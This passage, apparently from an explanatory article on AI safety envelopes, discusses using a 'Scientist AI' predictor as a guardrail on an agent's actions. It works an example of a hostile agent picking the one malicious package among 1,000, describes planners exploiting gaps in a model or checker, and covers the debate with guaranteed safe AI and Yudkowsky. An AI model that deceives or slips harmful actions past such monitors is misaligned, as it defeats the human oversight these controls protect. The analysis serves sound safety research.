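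Even a perfect risk estimate can mislead if it doesn't account for who chose the action. Suppose an agent asks to install one of 1,000 software packages, and the predictor has data showing that one is malicious but not which one. Its best estimate of the risk is one in 1,000 for each package. That is right if the agent chooses at random, but a hostile agent that knows which package is malicious will choose that one.

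The guardrail should therefore estimate the risk given that this particular agent chose this package. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent is hostile and knows which package is malicious, and it otherwise chooses at random, the risk is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.001 \approx 0.101$$

or about 10 per cent. Scientist AI is supposed to be able to predict how deceptive agents behave, so in principle it could make this calculation. But the result depends almost entirely on the chance that the agent is hostile, which nobody can yet measure well. At 10 per cent, the guardrail would also refuse all 1,000 packages, including the 999 harmless ones.

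Bengio and colleagues anticipated some of these problems in 2025, when they warned that a planner relying on an overconfident model will find "false treasures", plans that look good only because the model is wrong. They propose considering every plausible explanation of the data. If one explanation implies no harm and the only other, equally likely, implies a 20 per cent chance of harm, the estimated chance should be 10 per cent. The guardrail can also reject an action if it is dangerous under any plausible reading of the safety rules, which makes loopholes in their wording harder to exploit.

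This helps only if the predictor considers the right explanation. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where the searcher can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. They suggest giving the predictor every theory that human scientists have proposed, using stricter thresholds where its estimates are uncertain, and letting it reason for longer about suspicious requests. These measures should reduce the number of explanations the predictor misses, but a planner that understands something no human scientist does could still exploit one.

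There is little evidence yet from real systems. Zhao and colleagues found that giving the forecasts of ordinary language models more influence over an agent did not steadily make it safer. They measured the forecasts' reliability on recordings of earlier runs, so no agent was choosing actions to mislead the forecaster. Scientist AIs, which were not tested, might forecast better, but a hostile agent would also be a harder test.

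*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate its likely benefits and harms, and other controls would check it separately. An exact rule, such as a ban on changing certain files, would still hold even if the agent had learned to fool the predictor.

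### What the dispute turns on

Supporters of all three approaches would put an envelope around a powerful AI, and none of them would rely mainly on a list of forbidden actions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* gives a mathematical reason for this. Infinitely many programs do the same harmful thing, so any finite list of forbidden programs misses some.

Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI also overlap. Bengio works on both, and Dalrymple and colleagues discuss his approach as one way to learn a world model. The non-adversarial principle is compatible with either, as long as developers first do what they can to make sure the AI isn't looking for ways to escape the safety envelope.

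They disagree about whether anyone can build a checker with no gaps that a more capable AI could exploit, for the tasks people want the AI to do. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI expect this to be possible for enough valuable tasks. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that people could never be confident that a checker had no such gaps. LawZero hopes a checker can keep up with a capable agent by being highly capable itself, without acquiring goals of its own.

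Whether to rely on the envelope probably depends on the task. An exact check, such as a spending limit or the verification of a mathematical proof, leaves a capable planner very little to exploit, so even a hostile planner can safely do some useful work behind it. For emails, new organisms or the management of a company, nobody has a specification or world model that is nearly as exact, and Yudkowsky's advice not to rely on the envelope is much harder to dismiss. A learned predictor might narrow this gap. To find out, researchers would have to train a capable agent to get harmful actions past the predictor and count how often it succeeded.
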